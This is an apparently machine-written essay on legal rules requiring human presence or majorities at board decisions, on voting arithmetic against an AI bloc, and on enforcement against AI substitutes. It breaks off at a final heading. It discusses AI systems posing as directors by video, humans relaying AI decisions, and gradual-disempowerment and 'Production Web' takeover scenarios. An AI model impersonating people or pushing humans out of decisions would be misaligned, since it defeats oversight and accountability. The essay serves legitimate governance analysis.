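# Rules requiring humans at decision meetings, and how they could be enforced against AI substitutes

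## What a human-presence rule says and what it would have to prove

A human-presence rule makes a decision by a board, committee or public body valid only if a stated number or share of the participants are human. It works like the attendance rules these bodies already have, except that someone must also be able to tell which participants are human.

Suppose a company board has nine seats, five held by humans and four by AI systems, and under the company's constitution no decision counts unless five humans attend. The rule is stricter than it looks, because if one human is absent, the other eight members can't decide anything. It also leaves gaps. A director might attend by video, where a generated face could pass for hers. All five humans might attend in person but vote as a chatbot on their phones suggests. Or four of them might think hard, vote no and lose, because four AI votes and one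 human vote make a majority of nine.

The imaginary board would be unlawful in most countries. Directors must generally be natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, as Bana and Julka note in *The rise of AI board members* (2026). The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024) is one law that requires this. Some legal writers want to loosen the requirement. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, would let companies add AI directors to human ones, and Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes AI systems as independent directors. Under Li's proposal, the AI directors would stay in the minority and the law would require a certain number of human directors beside them, as Heminway (2026) explains in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, so the proposal nearly amounts to a human-presence rule. By contrast, a draft bill in Delaware describes an "Artificial Intelligence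 Company" that would need no directors at all, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

### A quorum of humans and a human in the loop

Human-presence rules build on an older idea, the quorum, which is the minimum number of members who must be present for a body to decide validly. BoardSource's *What is a Quorum?*, a guide for nonprofit boards, explains that a quorum stops a small number of members from binding the whole organisation. A human quorum counts only human members, to guard against a full meeting with hardly any people in it. A human majority rule sets a share rather than a number, requiring humans to make up more than half of the members or cast more than half of the votes.

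Much of the law and research on keeping people involved in automated decisions concerns the human in the loop, a person who must act before an automated process takes effect, such as a bank clerk who has to approve each loan that a program proposes. A director's position is different, which limits what studies of clerks can show about boards. The clerk can stop a loan by refusing it, but a motion may pass even if a director votes no. Any trained clerk can review the loans, whereas a director's seat is held by appointment and can't simply be filled by someone else. The director also takes part in a discussion instead of reviewing an output, and may hear four systems present the same argument one after another. Li names "super directors" who dominate the board's discussions as one of the risks of her own proposal.

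*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes a little closer to the mixed meeting by studying one person who takes advice from a panel of AI advisers. Small panels made people more accurate than a single adviser did, and larger panels brought no further benefit. That is some reason to doubt that four AI members would inform a board much better than two. But the advisers have no vote and the person has no human colleagues to consult, so the result is little evidence of who would prevail in a boardroom.

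### What the drafter has to settle

A rule can count seats, attendance or votes, and the same meeting can pass one count and fail another. Suppose the nine-seat board has an ordinary quorum of five members of any kind. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a paper on bodies that oversee or advise AI companies, calls a quorum like this natural because five is a majority of nine.

| Meeting | At least five seats are human | At least five humans attend | Humans are more than half of those attending | Humans cast more than half of the votes |
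|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans and two AI systems attend and vote | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Three humans and four AI systems attend and vote | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| All nine attend, two humans abstain | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |

Counting seats is easiest, since it only requires checking a register of members, but it allows meetings in which AI systems outnumber people. Counting votes comes closest to the decision itself, but a director with a conflict of interest has to abstain, and two such abstentions are enough to defeat the vote in the last row. Counting attendance avoids that problem but can let a director block a decision by staying away. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that too high a quorum can leave a board unable to adopt certain decisions and so bias it towards inaction. With a human quorum of five, a board with seven human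 members could still act with two of them absent, but the board with exactly five would need all of them to attend.

A human-presence rule also has to specify when people must be present. ORIC's *Quorum*, guidance from the Australian registrar of Indigenous corporations, requires a quorum both to start the business of a meeting and to continue it. The Adaptation Fund, which finances climate projects, requires its chair to verify the quorum at the start of a meeting and again when the board adopts a decision, according to its *Options to address the issue of an absence of a quorum* (2021). The later check matters more for human presence, because a director can log in, answer to her name and then walk away from the screen.

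The drafter must then say which decisions the rule covers. It could cover all of them, or only reserved decisions, those that only humans may authorise under the law or an organisation's own rules. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, cites a survey in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should go on making (the surveyor, Board Intelligence, sells AI software to boards). A short list of reserved decisions would spare the five humans many meetings. But somebody has to judge which decisions are reserved, and a large decision can reach the board as a series of small ones. Whoever plans the agenda would therefore have some say over when humans need to attend, and executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use an AI agent for agenda planning, among other things. Boards also make decisions without meeting, by signing a written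 resolution, and an attendance rule would not cover these unless the drafter extended it to signatures.

Existing advice helps least with deciding whether members may attend by video. *How to design an AI ethics board* expects the choice between in-person and remote meetings to matter less than most others. For a human-presence rule, it may matter more than any other, because an AI system can appear as a person on video. The rule needs to address remote attendance explicitly, because constitutions written before remote meetings became common may not expressly let remote participants count, as Better Boards points out in its guidance on quorums. The rule also needs to cover proxy votes, which one member casts on behalf of another. If proxies count towards the human total, one person holding four of them could count as five humans in a meeting where every other participant is an AI system.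 If AI members may hold proxies, an AI system could cast an absent human's vote. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's content moderation decisions, allows no proxies and meets in person except in exceptional circumstances. Its reasons had nothing to do with AI members, but a drafter could copy both provisions unchanged.

BoardSource treats any vote taken without a quorum as invalid, and the board must retake it. Elsewhere such a decision may be void, meaning it never had legal effect, or only voidable, meaning it stands until someone with the right to challenge it does so. A later meeting may also validate the decision if the organization's constitution allows it, according to *How a quorum applies to your board meeting*, a guide from the software vendor BoardPro.

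With an ordinary quorum, the choice of remedy seldom matters for long, because anyone in the room can count the people present. But a disguised AI system might not be discovered until two years later, after the company has borrowed money and bought a subsidiary on the basis of the AI's votes. Voiding every decision would punish lenders and sellers who did nothing wrong. Letting the remaining directors ratify everything afterwards would leave little reason to follow the rule. Making decisions voidable for a limited time after discovery looks like the least bad option, at least where outsiders have relied on them.

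### Three forms of AI substitute

An AI substitute is an AI system that fills a human's place, whether openly as a member, disguised as a person, or through a person who relays its decisions.

The best-documented open member is SKAI, which received a board seat and a vote from Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, in October 2025. By early January 2026 it had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each. At a briefing reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a director of the fund said SKAI had given an opinion on every item and, like the other members, voted for practically all of them. The financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. In a reply quoted in TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator said that only a natural person may sit on a board and that the status of independent director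 presupposes a person's professional judgement and personal responsibility. SKAI still sits on the board as a pilot, according to Birchall.

Other cases are weaker than they sound. International Holding, an Abu Dhabi company, appointed Aiden Insight in 2024, but only as an observer without a vote. Bana and Julka say that Vital, a system at the Hong Kong fund Deep Knowledge Ventures in 2014, had voting rights on investments, but Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) mentions that the system's status as AI was denied at the time. An AI that sits openly as a member poses no detection problem because everyone knows which seat it holds. The drafter need only decide how to count it.

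A system posing as a person would attend under a director's name, most plausibly by video. The head of Diligent, a board-software company, told Birchall that some executives already use digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. These rehearsals deceive nobody, but a human quorum gives a board a motive to send a replica to the meeting itself, because the other eight members would otherwise waste an afternoon whenever a director fell ill.

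The person who relays a system's decisions is harder to define, because directors may take advice. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to benchmark their decisions against the prediction of the company's AI, and many to rely on its output for tough judgement calls. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Heminway asks how different the present reliance on such tools is from the artificial directors that Li imagines. One way to distinguish advice from relayed decisions is to ask what would have made the director vote differently. Although the two kinds of director could cast identical votes for years, one who consults an AI system will reject its advice if she finds a bad assumption in it, while one who relays its decisions will change her vote only when the output changes.

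### What an inspector might have to establish

To find out whether the nine-seat board had kept its rule, an inspector might have to establish that a human was present, that it was the right human, that the judgement was that person's own, and that the judgement could affect the result. Each of these is harder to observe than the one before. Evidence on presence and identity comes from identity technology and past efforts to catch human stand-ins. Evidence on judgement comes from experiments on people who decide with AI, and evidence on effect comes mostly from observing organisations at work.

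Anyone in a meeting room can see whether a human is present. Over video, the inspector would need something like a liveness check, which tests whether a face or voice comes from a living person at that moment and not from a recording or a generated image. Another possibility is a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is human, designed not to reveal who they are.

Because of that design, the credential alone cannot show that the right human is present. An assistant who sits in for a director is a living human but not a board member. The inspector has to check that the person on the screen is the one the shareholders or a minister appointed, and check again at the vote if people can change places during the meeting. This takes more work than detecting a living face, but observable facts can still settle it.

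A person's presence at a meeting doesn't prove that the judgement was their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They describe users who approve so many prompts from AI agents that they stop paying close attention, and they point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. They are writing about a single person overseeing a stream of actions. A board votes on only a few items, so its members should suffer less fatigue from repetition, but automation bias can arise from a single persuasive recommendation.

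The likely result is rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves a proposal without having formed a judgement on it. Minutes rarely reveal this. On Samruk-Kazyna's board, SKAI and the human directors voted alike on nearly everything. The directors may have thought hard and agreed with SKAI, they may have followed it, or everyone, including SKAI, may have approved what management proposed.

A person's independent judgement may still have no effect on the decision. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human control is meaningful only if human choices truly shape the outcome. In their example, a physician who disputes an AI system's diagnosis must be able to revise the conclusion, and the revision must take effect. They concede that the concept of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates on autonomous weapons, has no agreed definition. Their condition also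 fits a board imperfectly, since a director who loses a fair vote has had her say even though she did not change the outcome. Under the legal standard of meaningful human involvement, the person must be able to change the outcome and must actually consider it.

An inspector can easily check what power the humans have on paper from the voting rules and the design of the software. To judge whether their decisions have any effect in practice, the inspector also has to know what the organisation would have done had they decided otherwise. If the AI systems have already placed the orders by the time the board meets, five attentive humans can vote no and change very little. The inspector therefore needs a case in which the humans did object, or has to create one. A seeded test, an audit that places known faults among real cases, measures how many the reviewers catch. The inspector can then follow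 each objection to see whether it stopped anything.

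## The case for a minimum human share and what it secures in a vote

Filling five of nine seats with humans costs money and slows a board down, so a rule that requires it needs a good reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest one, arguing that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. People exert some of their influence on these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. The rest comes from being needed, since a government that impoverishes its citizens loses tax revenue and soldiers can refuse orders.

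AI systems that do the same work would weaken both kinds of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people closely involved in decisions to become less competitive than companies that hand decisions to AI, which would put pressure on even reluctant owners to do the same. This can happen without anyone planning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how handing each decision to a machine may be reasonable, while doing so repeatedly weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions. It also notes that people routinely delegate and keep the power to change the rules, and it calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

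All of this is a forecast based on incentives and historical parallels. The most useful parallel in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing them. This is decent evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less, but weaker evidence about companies, which already answer to shareholders rather than the public.

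A human-presence rule would restore a small part of the old dependence on people. If a board can't decide without five people, those five can block a decision by staying away, much as soldiers can refuse to fight. But the company would need only their attendance. The rule would not increase its need for anyone else as a worker or customer, and the five directors might have little in common with the people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

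### Automated companies that still have boards

Andrew Critch told a version of this story in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "Production Web", companies buy software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with one another, until they need nothing from outside. Goods become very cheap and most people are content. By the time people realise the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland and drinking water eventually run out.

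Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process whose outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. His main example is competitive pressure to produce.

The automated companies in these stories still have human board members, so a human quorum would have changed nothing. The board members are "concerned and overwhelmed" and can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Human presence also makes no difference in another of Critch's stories, in which two countries post people to watch their missile-warning systems, with public instructions to retaliate if the systems report an attack. One system malfunctions, the people follow their instructions, and the war is as total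 as in the version without them.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, retells the Production Web story and adds companies that insist on keeping human workers. These companies quickly fall behind because they can't match their competitors' prices. The paper then identifies two pressures: companies automate to work faster internally, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those reply faster. Under a human-presence rule, a board that waits for its humans could therefore lose trading partners as well as time.

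Stories can't establish how likely any of this is. The closest real event in *TASRA* is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from several firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. That supports requiring that people be able to intervene, which is a weaker requirement than having them approve each decision.

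None of these works proposes a numerical human share of votes, and a short search of later writing on disempowerment and on AI directors found no developed proposal for one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems primarily make, but set no limit. Li's plan to keep AI directors in a minority comes closer, although its purpose is to make boards more independent of management. Kelley's *Codifying Command* (2026) also favours mixed boards, with AI complementing human directors instead of replacing them.

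The closest available figures for a minimum human share concern tasks rather than seats at a meeting. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a population that loses skills by delegating to AI and then requires it to do between 10% and 40% of its tasks unaided. In one setting, a requirement of 20%, equivalent to one day without AI in a five-day week, raised the population's final skill level from 0.159 to 0.305 on a scale where 0.5 counts as resilient. Even if the simulation is right, this result doesn't justify reserving 20% of seats for humans. Experiments that vary the human share directly have barely started. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes groups in which AI agents made up 0% to 75% of the members, but only six people took part in the 75% condition, and their task was to reach a shared description with a partner rather than to vote.

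### Five independent humans against a bloc of four

Even without a number from the literature, a drafter can work out what effect a given number would have. Suppose the four AI members of the nine-seat board always vote together, perhaps because they all run on the same model. The five humans vote independently, each as likely to say yes as no. Everyone attends, nobody abstains, and five votes carry a motion.

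This board satisfies a human majority rule whether the rule counts members or votes. Yet the AI bloc wins unless all five humans vote against it. The chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the bloc wins 96.9% of the time.

That figure slightly overstates the bloc's influence, since five humans voting alone would have passed half of the motions it supports anyway. The bloc's support raises a motion's chance of passing from 50% to 96.9%. On a board of five humans, a director's vote decides the outcome whenever the other four split evenly, which happens 3 times in 8. With the bloc present, her vote decides the outcome only if the other four all oppose the bloc, which happens 1 time in 16.

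Directors with views of their own may not vote at even odds. Suppose the bloc supports an unpopular motion, and each human opposes it with probability 0.8. All five oppose it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the motion still passes about 67% of the time. A board of only those five humans would pass it about 6% of the time. The bloc loses more often than it wins only if each human opposes the motion with a probability above about 0.87.

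A motion's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of AI seats. The table gives that chance for a board of nine if every AI member supports the motion.

| AI seats | Human seats | Humans vote at even odds | Each human opposes with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 8 | 64% | 6% |
| 2 | 7 | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | 89% | 34% |
| 4 | 5 | 97% | 67% |

All of these boards satisfy a rule that more than half the members be human. A drafter who wants humans to be able to block an unpopular motion should probably allow at most two AI seats or change how the board counts votes. For the board of five humans and four AI members, four ways of counting give quite different results, again assuming each human is equally likely to vote for or against.

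| Votes needed to pass a motion | A motion the bloc supports passes | A motion the bloc opposes fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 31 in 32 | 31 in 32 |
| Seven of nine | 1 in 2 | Always |
| Five of nine, including three of the five humans | 1 in 2 | 31 in 32 |
| Three of the five humans, with AI votes ignored | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

The seven-vote rule corresponds to a 67% majority, which *How to design an AI ethics board* mentions as an option for certain decisions. Under this rule, the bloc must win over three humans to pass a motion, but five united humans can pass nothing without AI support. Requiring a second majority among the humans instead would still make the bloc win over three of them, and would leave it slightly less power to block. A motion the bloc opposes could then pass with five votes, though that would take every human.

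The power to block is easy to overlook because a board that fails to act appears to have done nothing. But humans would want to be able to switch AI suppliers, or take away the AI members' votes, over the bloc's opposition. Both advantages are removed only if the board counts human votes alone, which makes the AI members advisers, whatever the company calls them.

Absences can remove the protection that a human majority of seats provides. *How to design an AI ethics board* explains that a constitution may require a majority of all members or only of those present. Meta's Oversight Board counts those present. Under that rule, if two humans miss the nine-seat board's meeting, seven members remain and the bloc's four votes can pass anything alone. Requiring five humans for a quorum prevents this, though the protection is limited.

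Everything so far assumes that the humans vote independently. If they vote together, they defeat the bloc by five votes to four. They don't have to agree on the motion, because they could vote among themselves beforehand and all follow the result. That would give a majority of the humans control of the board without any change to its constitution. But if one human breaks the agreement and votes with the bloc, the bloc has five votes and wins. The same happens if one of the five is in effect an AI substitute, relaying the votes of the system behind the four AI members.

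Humans may also move towards the bloc's position without anyone relaying anything. *More Isn't Always Better* starts from long-standing research in social psychology finding that how much people conform depends on the size of the group and of its majority. Four members who agree before the discussion begins could put pressure on each director, and the calculation would then understate the bloc's influence. It would overstate that influence if the AI members came from different suppliers and often disagreed.

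### What waiting for people costs

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the cost of leaving one step of a process at human speed. Suppose that an acquisition takes 100 days: 90 for research, valuation and drafting, and 10 for directors to read the papers and meet. AI systems then do the 90 days of work 100 times faster, in 0.9 days. The directors still take 10. The whole process now lasts 10.9 days, which makes it about 9.2 times faster:

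1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

The whole process can never be more than 10 times faster while the directors take 10 days, however fast the AI systems become. The directors used to account for a tenth of the time and now account for 92% of it, so anyone who wants to speed it up further will look at them first. A competitor that runs every step 100 times faster, including the directors' step, finishes in one day.

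Whether the extra ten days matter depends on the decision. A bond trader would lose the deal, while a company choosing a factory site probably wouldn't notice. Limiting the rule to reserved decisions also reduces the average delay considerably. If one decision in twenty goes to the humans and takes 10.9 days while the others take one day each, the average is about 1.5 days, provided the humans keep up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of many AI agents can fail. Once decisions arrive faster than the board can read about them, a queue forms, and the directors must either let it grow or read less about each decision.

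Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. The paper therefore calls for mandatory human deliberation on high-impact decisions and accepts the resulting delay. In its simulation, the usual safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, postpone an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. Those dates depend entirely on how the model is set up, so they are weak evidence of when the loss would happen. The argument about practice is more plausible, but it applies only to directors who actually deliberate.

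### When breaking the rule pays

A company that loses time and money to the rule has a reason to cheat. If it cares only about money, the rule deters it when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the saving. For example, if replacing a director with an AI substitute saves $200,000 in fees and delays, and inspectors catch 2% of substitutes, the penalty must exceed $200,000 / 0.02, or $10 million. If inspectors caught 20%, the penalty would have to exceed only $1 million.

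A very high penalty can't make up for poor detection, because companies can't pay more than they have. A subsidiary with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, so inspectors would need to catch more than about 7% of substitutes before any fine could deter it. Companies also care about their reputation, and directors may obey the law because it is the law, so the condition is a rough guide to the hardest cases. It also leaves out the possibility of cancelling the decision itself, which could hurt a company that has just made a large acquisition more than any fine.

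The saving is likely to rise above $200,000. As the automated part of the work speeds up, the wait for humans takes up a larger share of the total time and costs more relative to what competitors can do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they expect some companies to delegate to AI regardless of what the law says. A fine fixed in dollars may therefore deter fewer companies each year.

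### Objections to a human share

Human directors might make worse decisions as well as slower ones. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains. On a board where the AI members are usually right, humans who can outvote them can reject good proposals.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that several humans with AI advice do better than one. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) compares one doctor working with an AI to a majority vote of three. The vote raised the score for accepting the AI's correct advice when doctors had been wrong from 0.78 to 0.85, and the score for keeping to their own judgement when the AI was wrong from 0.74 to 0.96. Groups of up to nine did little better than groups of three. The AI had no vote, so the result favours counting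 only human votes over giving AI members seats beside the humans. The result may not carry over to boards, because a proposed merger, unlike a diagnosis, may have no correct answer that anyone could check, and because directors talk before they vote and so tend to share one another's mistakes.

Even if humans add nothing to the quality of decisions, a board may need them for legitimacy. Courts generally defer to directors' business decisions, even those that turn out badly, a principle American law calls the business judgment rule. According to Montagnani and Passador (2026), this deference rests on the assumption that humans exercised judgement in making the decision, which is becoming doubtful as algorithms shape more of what boards do. A human-presence rule would help preserve that assumption, but only if the humans exercise some judgement. If they rubber-stamp an AI system's proposal,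 a court has no more reason to defer than if no humans had attended.

Another argument for a minimum human share is accountability. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes two law professors on Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents. Christopher Bruner sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could do, and David Hoffman worries about "outsourcing liability". Delaware's secretary of state responds that the law aims to define who is liable. Human directors can at least be sued or disqualified. But one responsible person would be enough for that, and a statute could instead make the owner liable. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a human answer for every decision, but a much weaker reason to require a human majority.

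Resnick (2026), a law student, suspects in *The Independence Illusion* that the insistence on human directors mainly protects the people who already sit on boards. Directors who pass every formal test of independence still owe their seats to management and move in the same social circles. Resnick cites the payments company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of a struggling music-streaming business owned by a friend of Block's founder, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase a terrible business decision but dismissed the shareholders' suit. Resnick thinks the requirement that directors be natural persons could come to look like a way to protect an elite, because an AI director has no friendships to influence it and engineers can audit and correct it. Daeenabi objects that the same requirement is out of keeping with freedom of contract.

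Resnick concedes that AI systems reflect their designers' biases but expects these biases to be easier to fix than friendships. Much depends on who does the fixing. If management chooses the supplier and writes the instructions, an AI director may depend on management more than any friend of the founder does. A human-presence rule doesn't have to settle this, because it could leave some seats open to AI members, who could argue against a bad deal. The voting math still gives Resnick some support. Humans defeat an AI bloc by voting together, and directors who owe their seats to the same chief executive are the most likely to do so. The boards that can most reliably outvote their AI members could therefore also be the least able to stand up to the chief executive.

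Companies might also leave. In Fortune (2026), the backers of the Delaware draft argue that without a legal home in the United States, AI-run business will "migrate offshore" to anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They have an interest in saying so, since one is Delaware's secretary of state and another runs a company that encodes law into AI systems. But the worry is common. In one version of the Production Web, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch and Russell warn that data-protection laws adopted in only a few places may affect where harmful algorithms operate, but not whether they do.

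Delaware's recent history shows that companies' threats to leave can work. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers propose corporate law changes* (2025) reports that close to 68% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, and that franchise revenue, at nearly $2 billion a year, is the state's second-largest source of income. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that deals in which a controlling shareholder stands on both sides need two approvals, one from an independent committee and one from a majority of the minority shareholders. Companies had believed that most such deals needed only one. After several well-known companies left or threatened to leave, legislators proposed a bill to keep companies in the state. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, and anger over a blocked pay package for Elon Musk contributed to it. But companies also complained about having to get a second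 approval, a requirement much like needing a second majority among the human directors.

Companies can most easily avoid a rule that applies only to those incorporated in one place, because they can reincorporate elsewhere. A government could instead apply the rule to every company that lists shares on its exchanges or sells to its public bodies, wherever the company is registered. Inspectors would then have to check meetings held abroad, possibly without help from the authorities there.

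## Who may sit, vote and be counted under company law

Several company laws already require human directors, so the drafter of a human-presence rule would have something to build on. But these laws control who may be a director much more closely than who takes part in a particular decision, so a company can obey them even when very few humans, or none, make the decision.

### What existing rules count

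Delaware has one of the stricter rules on who may sit on a board. Section 141(b) of its *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, though a board may have only one director. A majority of the total number of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a motion. A company's bylaws may lower the quorum, but not below a third of the total. A board of nine therefore needs five directors at a meeting by default, and three of those five can pass a motion. With the lowest quorum allowed, three directors can meet and two can bind the company.

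Delaware law bases a board's quorum on its total number of seats, including empty ones. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a company whose only remaining director had issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The board had three seats, so one director was not a quorum and could not validly do either.

The same reasoning can be applied to the imaginary board of five humans and four AI systems. If a Delaware court treated the AI appointments as void and those four seats as empty, a quorum would still be a majority of nine, so all five humans would have to attend. This is an odd result, because ordinary law would then require a human quorum for a board that is unlawful to begin with.

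Section 141(d) lets a company's founding document give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of the directors may not hold a majority of the votes. If one of nine directors has nine votes and the rest have one each, she holds nine of the seventeen votes and can carry any motion. References in the law to a majority of the directors then mean a majority of their votes, and this appears to apply to the quorum too. If a legislature admitted AI directors without changing this provision, a company could fill eight of nine seats with humans and still give control of the board to an AI system in the ninth.

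The attendance test is also easy to meet. Directors may take part by telephone or similar equipment if everyone can hear each other, and this counts as presence in person. An imitation of a director's voice would not lawfully count, but the provision does not require anyone to check who is speaking.

Delaware law sometimes counts one group of directors separately. A director may have a personal interest in a deal, for instance by owning part of the company on the other side. Under section 144, a majority of the directors without such an interest can protect most of these deals from challenge on that ground, even if those directors are too few for a quorum. A human-presence rule could count human directors in the same way.

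A rule requiring human directors could also copy the incentive company law gives for holding a separate vote on deals in which directors have an interest. A company that skips that vote may still defend the deal as fair, so it loses protection against lawsuits but not necessarily the deal. This would harm lenders and sellers less than voiding decisions. However, when most directors have an interest and a committee must approve the deal instead, the board itself determines who is disinterested. Letting a board certify which of its members are human would be risky.

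The UK requires far fewer humans. Under section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company must have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the section's official explanatory note, any legal person, including another company, may fill the remaining seats. A public company needs two directors, so one human and one company would be enough. On a board of nine, companies could hold eight seats. Section 155 sets no quorum and doesn't require the human to attend, so the eight could outvote her every time or, if the company's rules allowed it, meet without her.

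The consequences of having no human director are mild. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director* considers a company whose only human director resigns or dies, leaving one corporate director. The company is then in breach, and the government may direct it to appoint a human director within one to three months. Only failing to comply with the direction is an offence. The provision on directions does not cancel decisions the remaining director makes in the meantime.

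UK law also protects outsiders who deal with a badly constituted board. Under section 161, the acts of a person acting as a director remain valid even if it later emerges that the appointment was defective or that the person had no right to vote. This protects a bank that lends to a company whose director turns out to be disqualified. But the section refers to "a person", so a court would have to decide whether it covers an AI system that had posed as one.

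A newer provision, fully in force since 18 November 2025, forbids anyone to act as a director without having verified their identity. Breaking it is an offence for both the individual and the company, but the director's acts remain valid. The check doesn't establish who attended a particular meeting, but an inspector could start by comparing the verified identity with the face on the screen.

Like Delaware law, the law of Kazakhstan, a civil-law country, reserves every board seat for a natural person, at least as the country's financial regulator reads it. Yet the AI system SKAI has kept its seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, so a clear rule evidently isn't enough to remove an AI from a board.

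### Decisions without a meeting of humans

Directors often don't have to meet. Under section 141(f) of Delaware's company law, a board may act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically, unless the company's own rules forbid it. A board of nine that could pass a motion with three votes at a meeting needs all nine directors' consent to act without a meeting. This gives every human director a veto, which most of the voting rules for a mixed board of humans and AIs would not. But the directors don't have to discuss anything, and someone with access to a director's email account could supply her consent.

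Directors may also consent in advance, with the consent taking effect at a later time or when a specified event happens, up to 60 days after the director gives the instruction. The director must still be on the board at that point and must not have revoked the consent. Suppose all nine directors consent on 1 March to buying a rival's shares if the price falls below $40. If the price falls below $40 on 20 April, the board validly acts that day even though no director reviewed anything.

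When a written consent depends on a fixed price, the directors still make the judgement. If it instead took effect "when the forecasting system recommends buying", the system would choose the moment and, in effect, make the decision. A court might refuse to treat this as consent, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it. A human-presence rule that covers written consents would therefore need to limit the conditions directors can attach to them.

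Delegation leaves a bigger gap, because most company decisions never reach the full board. A Delaware board may give a committee of one director nearly all of its powers. For companies formed since July 1996, the main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that shareholders must also approve, such as most mergers. One human can therefore make decisions that would otherwise need a quorum of five. A human quorum requirement would have little effect unless it also applied to committees, at least for reserved decisions.

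Below the board, officers such as the chief executive run the business. Delaware's section on officers leaves their duties to the bylaws or the board and, unlike the section on directors, does not expressly require officers to be natural persons. An officer presumably still has to be a person in law, so a program could not be treasurer. But a human treasurer can let a program make payments, and a board that approves a purchasing policy once can leave thousands of later purchases to software.

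Corporate directors, which are companies that serve as directors of other companies, offer another route in countries that allow them. Until the 2006 Act, the UK did not restrict their appointment. In a 2017 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, a scholar defends "Board Service Providers", an idea developed with Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago. The scholar proposes that these firms serve on a company's board or, preferably, replace it. The two argue that limiting boards to natural persons rules out a valuable experiment.

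Although the proposal isn't about AI, a firm of this kind could replace its staff with AI systems without changing its client's register of directors. In the UK, a single human director alongside the firm would satisfy section 155. To check whether people had made a decision, an inspector would have to examine how the service firm reached it, and that firm might be in another country.

American limited liability companies, or LLCs, leave even more to private agreement. An LLC doesn't need a board, and its owners, called members, can set out in an operating agreement how it makes decisions. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 paper in Science arguing that existing law in several states doesn't clearly stop an AI from running a company. The members might agree that the company will do whatever a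 program recommends.

In the extreme version of this arrangement, the last member then leaves and the program goes on running a company with no members. This can last only if the relevant statute lets a company continue without members. Two companies that own each other might avoid the problem, since each would always have a member. But the lack of a clear prohibition gives less assurance than a ruling that such a company is valid, and a bank might well refuse to open an account for it.

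Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would dissolve any such company that had no member and bar one AI company from being the member of another. But an AI company might still own an ordinary Delaware LLC that owned the AI company. The draft does not expressly ban this loop, although the officials who must approve each applicant would probably object if they noticed it.

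### Whether an AI adviser breaches a duty

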